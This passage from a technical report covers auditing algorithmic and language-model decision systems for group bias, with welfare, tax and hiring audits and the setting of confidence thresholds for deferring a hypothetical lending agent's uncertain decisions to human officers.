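The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by 84%. Moving the threshold could not have achieved this, because the score would still have ranked patients by cost.

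The case also shows why an auditor should examine the scores at which the system acts. The average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th, but these averages don't show who misses out at the 97th percentile, where the system acts. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) develops a method that searches for errors in small regions of a model's predictions. Searching many regions creates more chances for a false alarm. In one simulated setting with no planted error, the method reported an error in 9.1% of runs, above its 5% target.

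### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model for bias before launch, corrected the bias it found, and then found a different bias in live use. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent those above a decision cut-off of 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, and left out gender, nationality and age.

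The city disclosed the model to journalists and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
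| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last measure shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. The other measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure, wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical, because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate in the third row, the city would also have to know which unflagged applicants needed no investigation.

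Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

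To correct the model, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest. Among people who had not, it did the reverse. The gap in wrong flags by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the model's existing bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, objected that a model could pass a test on nationality and still treat migrant women unfairly.

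The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. If they did not, the city had little evidence about cases the model missed.

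Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose the true shares were 50% and 7%, and the score was accurate for the training data. A score at the 0.56 cut-off corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 in that data. In the wider population, the odds would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. The exact figure is uncertain because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, which may differ from the share that needed investigation.

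A higher cut-off would have produced fewer wrong flags but might not have closed the gaps between groups. Lighthouse Reports has no firm explanation for why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the summer's applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would have been only 1.4 times its standard error.

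In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, although project staff had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### A British fraud model still in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audited a similar model and kept it. The model scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. It refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025.

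The department compared how often the model referred each group with how often staff then confirmed fraud. Compared with applicants aged 35 to 44, those aged 16 to 34 had higher rates of both, which the department took to mean that the model's referrals reflected real risk. In the other age groups, the model referred people more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed fraud less often. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff declined the referred requests at about the same rate. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

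The result for older and middle-aged applicants is a reasonable warning that the model may overstate their risk. The result for nationality is harder to interpret, because an accurate model would also refer more non-UK nationals if fraud were more common among their requests.

Staff receive both requests selected by the model and a random control group, and they do not know which requests came from the model. This makes their decisions a better check on the model than if they could see its risk rating. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. But the two measures in its fairness analysis do not use the control group. With enough control cases, the department could estimate how common fraud is in each group and how much of it the model misses.

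### Outcomes that nobody observes

Random cases are valuable because a system's own decisions usually determine which outcomes enter the records. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also occurs outside lending. A fraud office learns most about the people it investigates. A defendant in jail is unlikely to be arrested again, so a high risk score can look wrong because the court acted on it. ProPublica removed time in custody from one of its analyses for this reason.

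The missing outcomes can make it almost impossible to compare error rates between groups. In the earlier example, the lending agent approved 350 applicants from group B, 320 of whom repaid, and refused 650. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the false positive rate is zero. If all of them would have, it is 650/970, or 67%. For group A, the range is zero to 51%. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the bank's records alone which group has the higher rate of wrong refusals.

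If the bank instead approves 100 of the 650 at random and 12 repay, it can estimate that about 78 of the 650 would have repaid. That gives a false positive rate of about 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 27%. The other 88 loans default, so the estimate is expensive. A fraud office that checks a random sample of applications mainly uses staff time, although the checks also burden the people checked.

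Outcomes can also carry the bias of earlier decisions. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national childhood alert system in a Latin American country, which covered 3.9 million children. The model had learned to predict a particular state intervention, although officials presented its scores as a child's risk of vulnerability. The model therefore favoured children who resembled past cases and missed those the authorities had never noticed.

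The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children lacked a national identity number and were probably missing from the data, so the lower rate for foreign children may mean that the system was overlooking children who needed help. An auditor who regarded a high score as a burden might instead conclude that the model favoured foreign children. Auditors would need an independent measure of harm, much as Obermeyer and colleagues needed test results as well as bills, because more records of the same kind would not correct the gap in the data.

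### Missing group data

Many organisations don't record the traits that an auditor needs. DWP asks claimants optional equality questions, but fewer than 70% of those whom the Advances model referred gave usable answers. The department therefore analysed only one protected characteristic, age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It examined nationality, reported illness and couple status separately, and warned against using them as substitutes for protected characteristics. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, nevertheless treats such characteristics as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. The disparities it describes are a reason to investigate bias related to those traits, but auditors cannot use them to measure it.

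An auditor can instead infer group membership, though with some loss of accuracy. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied whom the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects for audit. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it statistically. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They gave a range because they could not determine a single figure from estimates of race. The study used more than 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023).

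Treating inferred race as if it were certain can hide part of a disparity. Suppose an agency audits 1.5% of group B and 0.5% of everyone else, a ratio of 3. A bias auditor infers each person's group from their name, and 80% of those labelled B belong to B, as do 5% of the others. If audit rates depend only on people's true group, the bias auditor will find rates of 1.3% and 0.55%, a ratio of about 2.4.

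Small groups and incomplete records can make these audits harder to interpret. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Gender was missing from 24% of them. Across the whole dataset, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes, but in middle-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, although this estimate used only 285 records. No one aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their complete absence looks more like the result of a rule or a gap in the records than of bias in how the software ranked people.

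### Finding the cause of a disparity

Operating records can show that groups fared differently without showing why. The Barcelona agency's staff chose search terms, a commercial platform returned a list of candidates, and staff then made a shortlist. The vendor did not disclose how its platform matched or ranked people, the agency did not record whom the search had excluded, and staff did not document their reasons. The dataset also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the gap for women in middle-salary jobs, but could not determine how much of it came from the software, the staff or differences between the candidates. The agency also did not systematically track whom employers hired.

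Journalists who audited a benefit-fraud model at Sweden's social insurance agency had a similar difficulty. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* says the agency refused to disclose the code or input variables, which would have helped explain the disparities. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the model after the journalists' findings led to an inquiry by the data protection authority.

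Knowing a model's inputs may not explain a disparity either. DWP assured the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, that its Advances model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). That makes direct use of nationality unlikely, but other inputs could still produce the higher referral rate. Neither the health score nor the IRS's selection of taxpayers used race, yet both produced racial disparities.

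In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the disparity to the choice of target. The disparity was concentrated among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS had chosen to prioritise excessive claims for refundable credits over other kinds of underpayment. When the researchers simulated a system that looked for the largest total underpayment and audited the same number of these claimants, the share of audited taxpayers who were Black fell. The simulated system also detected more unpaid tax, although the average audit cost more because more audits involved business income.

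## How an audit result is turned into an action threshold

To set an action threshold for the lending agent, the bank first needs a confidence score for each decision. It then weighs the cost of errors against the cost of review, checks that the score is equally reliable in groups A and B, and confirms that it has enough cases to judge this. The bank has to repeat the audit once the agent is in use. These steps come from separate lines of research, and few organisations have published a case that combines them.

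### Where the confidence number comes from

A conventional credit model estimates the probability of repayment, and the bank can work out its confidence from that. With a language-model agent, the bank has three main options. It can ask the agent to state its confidence as a number. It can read the token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, such as "approve" or "refuse". Or it can run the same application many times and use the share of runs that agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so an audit should specify which measure it tested.

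Stated confidence is much more reliable in some models than in others. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents and asked each question three times. In one condition the models received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to search the whole collection. The table shows the answers two of the models gave with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

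| Model | Documents | Answers at 90% or more | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole collection | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Whole collection | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

With a 90% action threshold and only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol would have acted on all 123 answers, 21 of them wrong. Claude Fable 5 would have acted on 97, five of them wrong. The test was small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so GPT-5.6-sol may be less overconfident than these figures suggest.

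ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also found large differences. They asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest. Small models may be unusable for this purpose: *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

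The closest evidence to lending for token probabilities comes from an older paper, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). In it, 17 language models used ten facts from US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the scores and the actual outcomes was 0.24 when the scores came from token probabilities and 0.05 when the model stated a number. A standard classifier trained on 1.5 million census records had a gap close to zero. A bank with good repayment records might therefore get a better confidence number from a separate classifier than from the agent.

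However, stated numbers are not always better than token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that the method of comparison can change which looks better even when the answers are the same.

Agreement between runs can be misleading because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 people who each put difficult science and mathematics questions to models 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with newer models, that error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

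Agreement between models from different companies isn't independent confirmation. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 science questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as expected by chance.

Confidence also tends to be less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged a model's stated confidence over the runs that agreed on an answer. The calibration error was 17.6 points on data similar to the model's training data and 30.5 points on other data. Further training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points. If group B's applications look less like a lending agent's training cases, the agent's confidence may be less reliable for them.

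*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent working in several steps should report the probability that the whole task succeeds rather than its confidence at each step, because more than one action may be right at any given step. Agents are often poor at estimating this probability. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their chance of completing computer tasks before they started. On one set of tasks, the predictions were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

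An agent's estimate of its chance of success does not necessarily improve once it starts work. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for information to answer 300 questions and got 72% right. It overestimated its chance of success by about 25 points at early steps and 61 points at late ones, although only 13 estimates came from late steps.

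The bank should ask for confidence in the final loan decision and test that number against outcomes, rather than multiply the confidence of the steps. Five steps that are each 98% likely to be right have a 90% chance of all being right only if their errors are independent. Lin and colleagues tested a smaller model on simulated household tasks and found that errors tended to occur together. Multiplying the actual accuracy of the first 20 steps implied that 49% of attempts would reach that point without an error, but 62% did.

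### The cost rule

The rule for choosing a threshold goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a review costs R, a wrong action costs L, and the agent's decision has probability p of being right. Acting costs (1 − p) × L on average, and review costs R. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × L ≤ R, or

p ≥ 1 − R/L

If an officer's review costs $50 and a wrong decision costs $500, the confidence threshold is 1 − 50/500 = 0.90. At 95% confidence, wrong decisions by the agent cost an average of $25 per case, which is less than a review, so the agent should decide. At 80%, the average is $100, so an officer should decide.

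*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the agent only needs to know which side of the threshold a case's probability falls on, not the exact probability. Errors in confidence therefore matter most when they move cases across the threshold. At a 90% threshold, an agent that states 99% when the truth is 93% still makes the right choice, but one that states 92% when the truth is 84% makes the wrong one.

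*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that review is worthwhile only if it costs less than a random guess would on average. For a choice between two options, a guess is wrong half the time, so a review that costs more than half of L, the cost of a wrong decision, is never worthwhile.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals usually have different costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes rules that set two thresholds to account for this. Suppose a bank loses $4,000 when a borrower defaults, forgoes $1,000 when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and pays $50 for each review. Its agent then needs 98.75% confidence to approve a loan without review, but only 95% to refuse one.

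The lower threshold for refusals depends on whose losses the bank counts. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant $1,500, the total loss is $2,500 and the threshold rises to 98%. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore let its agent refuse people at a lower confidence than a bank that also counts applicants' losses.

The cost of review can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which it differs from case to case. Varying the cost could create another disparity. If group B's applications took officers twice as long, the cost of review would be $100 and the threshold for those cases would fall to 80%. The agent would then decide more of group B's applications alone because they needed more work. The bank may prefer to use one average review cost for everyone.

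The basic rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they decide a fraction q of their cases wrongly, review costs R + qL and the threshold becomes 1 − q − R/L. A 5% reviewer error rate lowers it from 90% to 85%. Lin and colleagues describe a more general approach, called learning to defer, in which the system sends a case to a person when that person is expected to handle it better by enough to justify the cost. To use it, the bank would have to audit its officers as well as its agent, because the officers' error rates may also differ between groups.

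With an agent, the timing of a review can matter as much as confidence. A review can prevent the harm if it happens before the agent sends a refusal letter, but may come too late afterwards. In the household tasks, two models made their first errors between a fifth and a third of the way through, on average, with a stated confidence of about 85% in the action. No more than about one in ten of those attempts succeeded. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that the decision to intervene should depend on how much intervening would improve the outcome, which a single risk threshold may not capture.

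### Checking calibration within groups

The cost rule works only if 90% confidence means about the same thing in every group. Cruz and colleagues found that one version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. Most of the other models they tested showed smaller differences, and some showed differences in the opposite direction. In lending, a gap of 0.17 could lead an agent to refer a Black applicant to a loan officer but approve an equally creditworthy Asian applicant.

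In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical consumer lender whose scores are calibrated overall but not within groups. They express uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no decision is another way of stating confidence, with 90% confidence corresponding to about 0.47 bits. They point out that a group can fall into the uncertain range because its credit histories are incomplete, or because the model's estimates for that group contain an error the lender could correct. The lender should therefore look for correctable errors before moving the threshold.

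Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and the bank knows the right decision for every one. The table shows the cases where the agent's stated confidence was at least 90%.

| Stated confidence | Group A: right decisions | Group B: right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 276 of 300 (92%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| 95% or more | 291 of 300 (97%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |

In the lower band, the agent was right in 360 of 400 cases, or 90%, so an audit of the two groups together would find no problem. But in group B, 16% of these decisions were wrong. Acting on a decision in this band therefore costs an average of 0.16 × $500 = $80 for group B and $40 for group A, compared with $50 for a review.

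The bank could recalibrate the agent's confidence, raise the threshold for everyone, set a separate threshold for group B, or stop letting the agent make these decisions. The next table compares the results, assuming that officers make no mistakes.

| Remedy | Decided by the agent: A, B | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 90% threshold | 600, 500 | 69 | $34,500 |
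| Raise it to 95% for everyone | 300, 400 | 29 | $34,500 |
| Raise it to 95% for group B, or recalibrate group B | 600, 400 | 53 | $31,500 |
| Withdraw all these decisions | 0, 0 | 0 | $55,000 |

Raising the threshold for everyone prevents 40 errors but saves no money, because it also sends 300 of group A's decisions to review. Raising it for group B alone is the cheapest option, but it widens the gap in coverage from 10 to 20 percentage points, because the agent would decide 60% of group A's applications and 40% of group B's. It would also treat applications with the same stated confidence differently because of the applicant's group, which the law may forbid.

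Recalibration replaces the stated confidence with the accuracy that the audit found. Group B's decisions in the lower band are assigned a confidence of 84% and go to an officer, so the immediate result is the same as with a separate threshold. Recalibration can also increase coverage. If group B's decisions at a stated 85% to 90% were right 93% of the time, the agent could start making them alone.

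Correcting confidence separately for each group still uses group membership, which the bank may be able to avoid. If most of the errors come from applications with short credit histories, it can lower the agent's confidence for all such applications, regardless of group. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) adjusts confidence separately for different slices of the data, which could be demographic groups. It warns that someone could misuse the method to make calibration worse for a chosen group.

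Recalibration cannot make an agent better at distinguishing good decisions from bad ones. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on the household tasks, the average calibration error fell from 0.65 to almost zero because nearly every attempt received the same estimate, close to the model's average success rate of 11% across the points they tested. If recalibration gave every decision about group B 84% confidence, a 90% threshold would send them all to officers.

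Errors in the estimates also weaken the case for a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and reviews when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the bank, this could mean one threshold for approvals and another for refusals, even if the two kinds of error cost the same. The agent would not need to know any applicant's group to apply these thresholds.

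When the bank cannot trust the confidence number at all, it makes sense to stop the system from making a kind of decision, such as refusals. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating.

The best remedy also depends on how often the officers make mistakes. If they got 8% of group B's lower-band cases wrong, a review would cost $50 + 0.08 × $500 = $90, including the cost of their errors. The agent's decisions cost $80, so sending the cases to officers would raise the cost even though the agent is overconfident.

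### Gates, impact ratios and confident bias

Many audits end in a pass or a fail, which determines whether an organisation may use a system but not which cases the system should decide. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit risk, in which the researchers set limits for their own model in advance. The model passed on disparity between groups (0.064 against a limit of 0.10) but failed on calibration error (0.117 against a limit of 0.05). Neither result is enough to decide whether a loan decision with 92% confidence should go to an officer. Because of the calibration failure, however, the bank should not compare the model's confidence with any threshold until it has fixed the calibration. A bank can therefore use pass-or-fail limits to decide whether the agent may act at all, and a numerical confidence threshold to decide which cases it handles.

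A low impact ratio can't set the threshold, because the cost rule depends on how often decisions are wrong and the ratio measures only how often each group gets a loan. Raising the threshold may not change the ratio, either. If officers made the same decisions as the lending agent, the ratio would stay at 0.70 at any threshold. The bank would have to approve 50 more applicants from group B to reach 0.80 while group A's approvals stayed at 500. A low ratio is a reason to investigate the decision cut-off, the data and the agent's errors. If the bank finds that the agent is overconfident about group B, it can use that finding to change the threshold.

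A system can also be both biased and confident. Suppose the bank's officers used to refuse applicants with gaps in employment, which are more common in group B, though many of these applicants would have repaid. An agent trained on those decisions refuses similar applicants with 97% confidence. If auditors count a decision as right when it matches the officers' decisions, they may find the agent right 97% of the time. The agent then passes the confidence test, and raising the threshold from 90% to 95% sends none of these refusals to review. Running each application 50 times would not help, because the agent would refuse it every time.

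The American health score described earlier had a similar fault, because it predicted cost well but not illness. To detect this kind of bias, the bank could check whether a random sample of applicants the agent would have refused repaid their loans.

Confident errors can also be more common in some groups even when the records are accurate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five collections of images and text and found that the groups for which a model was least accurate had disproportionately many high-confidence errors. A threshold catches only low-confidence errors, so it can miss many of the errors that affect those groups.

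### How many cases the audit needs

A group's accuracy near the threshold is often uncertain because few cases fall there. If the agent makes no errors in n independent cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below e when

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show an error rate below 10%, the bank needs 29 cases without an error, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. To show a rate below 1%, it needs 299. If the sample contains one error, showing a rate below 10% takes 46 cases, and with two errors it takes 61.

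Real samples contain errors, so they usually have to be much larger. Group A's lower band had 24 errors in 300 cases, or 8%. The bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 11%, so even 300 cases are too few to show that it is under 10%.

Group B's lower band had 16 errors in 100 cases. If the true error rate were 10%, chance would produce 16 or more errors about 4% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is above 10% if the bank planned to test only this band, but much weaker evidence if it checked many bands and groups.

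The bank therefore has to decide whether the agent may act until an audit shows that it is unreliable, or only after an audit shows that it is reliable. The first rule gives small groups the least protection, because problems affecting them are the hardest to demonstrate. The second makes them wait for officers more often, but it is safer when errors are serious, provided that the officers are good at their job and the wait is short.

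### Thresholds with a guarantee

If the bank tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the lowest one that meets its error limit, that threshold might have passed only by luck. Several methods correct for this. Statisticians call them distribution-free because they make no assumption about the shape of the data, and they don't require the agent's confidence to be calibrated.

Learn then Test treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. In one version, the bank starts with a strict threshold, such as 99%, and checks whether the data rule out an error rate above 10% at the 5% significance level. If they do, the bank tests 95%, then 90%, and stops at the first failure. There is at least a 95% chance that the last threshold to pass keeps the error rate at or below 10%.

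This guarantee covers the average of all the decisions the agent makes alone, which can hide a problem near the threshold. At a 90% threshold, the agent gets 36 of group B's 500 decisions wrong, or 7.2%. If the true error rate were 10%, 36 or fewer errors would occur only about 2% of the time, so the threshold passes. Yet 16% of the decisions between 90% and 95% are wrong, and the cost rule would send them to officers. The bank could catch this by also testing the band just above the threshold.

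Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead. It suits losses that can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, such as the share of all applications that the agent decides alone and gets wrong. For n past cases of which the agent would have got k wrong on its own, the bank picks the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. Suppose the bank's limit is 3.5% and it is choosing between thresholds of 90% and 95%. At 90%, the figure is 34/1,001 = 3.4% for group A, which passes, and 37/1,001 = 3.7% for group B, which does not. At 95%, group B's figure is 2.1%. If the bank combined the groups, the figure at 90% would be 70/2,001, which is just under 3.5%, and it would keep the lower threshold for everyone. The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples, so it is weaker than the one from Learn then Test.

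A related method, conformal prediction, has been used in robotics. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a planner in which a language model proposes several actions for a robot and scores each one. Its developers used instructions with known correct actions to set a score threshold, so that the actions above it would include the correct one with a chosen probability. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

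The same method could work for a loan, with "approve" and "refuse" as the possible actions. A 90% guarantee would cover all applications together, so fewer than 90% of the decisions the agent made alone might be right. When both actions pass, one of them must be right, so all the failures fall on the other cases. If the agent acted alone on half the applications, as many as 20% of those decisions could be wrong.

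Equalised coverage applies this kind of guarantee to each group separately. Coverage here is the probability that the set includes the right answer, not the share of cases the agent decides. The bank would calibrate on past cases from A and B separately, so that the sets included the right decision equally often in both groups. If the agent's predictions were worse for group B, more of B's sets would include both actions, and more of its applicants would wait for an officer. The bank would need enough past cases from each group and would have to know each new applicant's group.

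Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy in many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 55, and women over 55. An algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level at which the two differ by more than a set tolerance, corrects the confidence there, and repeats until it finds no more. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to groups of prompts, with the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, so that its average confidence looks right. Multicalibration improves the confidence number but does not choose a threshold, so the bank would still need the cost rule. It also cannot correct the confidence for groups that the bank has not defined or that have too few cases.

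All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the past ones used to set the threshold. A recession, a new type of customer or an update to the vendor's model could break that assumption without any visible change in the agent's confidence. The bank also needs to know which past decisions were right, which lenders rarely know for applicants they refused.

### Auditing again once the agent is working

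After the bank sets the threshold, officers see only the cases below it, so they may learn nothing about the mistakes the agent makes when it decides alone. Lin and colleagues note that when confidence determines whether a system stops, it also determines which cases an evaluator sees, and that the evaluation has to switch off this control or correct for it. The bank can do this by sending officers a random sample of the cases the agent would otherwise decide alone, without showing them the agent's answers.

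If the bank checked 25 such decisions about group B each month, at a cost of $1,250, and the officers found no errors, it would need just over a month to show that the error rate was below 10%, and a year to show that it was below 1%. The officers' judgments are an imperfect standard because, as Sargeant and colleagues point out, a reviewer has no better access than the model to what the borrower will do. The bank should therefore compare the early results with repayments as they arrive.

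The deferred cases need an audit too. If the agent records the decision it would have made, the bank can compare that decision with the final outcome. The bank may find that when the agent stated 85% to 90% confidence about group B applicants, it would have been right 95% of the time. Those applicants are then waiting for reviews that the cost rule does not justify, and the bank should recalibrate the agent or lower the threshold.

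The bank should also decide in advance which results would reduce the agent's autonomy. For example, it could suspend the agent's decisions about a group after five or more errors in a monthly sample of 25. If the true error rate were 5%, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate rose to 16%, the rule would have only a 37% chance of detecting the change in a given month and a 75% chance within three months. A larger sample would detect it sooner. The bank should reduce autonomy without waiting for errors after events such as a new version of the model, a change to its instructions, or a sudden shift in who applies. It could then send every case to officers until it had enough new results to set the threshold again.

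## Experiments on deferring uncertain cases to people

Deferral reduces bias only if the agent's confidence tends to be below the action threshold when it makes errors about each group, and the people who review those cases get more of them right than the agent would. Experiments on datasets show at what confidence levels a model makes errors, and experiments with people show how reviewers respond to its advice.

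### Accuracy by group as the threshold rises

Jones and colleagues found that confident errors were concentrated in the groups a model served worst. They used five datasets that each contain a misleading cue. In one, a set of celebrity photographs, blond people are usually women, so a model can learn to judge hair colour partly by gender. They grouped the cases by the right answer and the cue, so blond men formed one group. They then raised the confidence threshold and tracked the accuracy of the answers the model still gave.

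| Collection | Question | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst-served group as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is this person blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Background | Rose, then fell |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Rose, then fell |
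| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose in all five collections, so a developer who watched only the average would have seen steady improvement. Even in MultiNLI, where the threshold helped every group, it helped the group with the lowest accuracy least. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group's rose from 77% to 95%.

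In the X-ray collection, the worst-served group tended to be patients who had fluid around the lung but no support device. Doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated these patients, who therefore have the most to gain from a correct answer. But most of the groups in these experiments are not protected groups, so the results are better evidence of how a threshold can fail than of which people it will serve badly.

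The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose an agent assesses 900 applications from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the bank starts letting it act only when it is at least 90% confident.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right if the agent decides them all | 792 (88%) | 66 (66%) | 858 (86%) |
| Applications at 90% confidence or more | 600 | 40 | 640 |
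| Right among those | 582 (97%) | 24 (60%) | 606 (95%) |

The threshold raises the agent's overall accuracy from 86% to 95% but lowers its accuracy for the small group from 66% to 60%. The agent still makes fewer wrong decisions about that group, 16 instead of 34, but it is less accurate on the cases it decides than it would have been on the cases it defers to people.

### Why accuracy can fall

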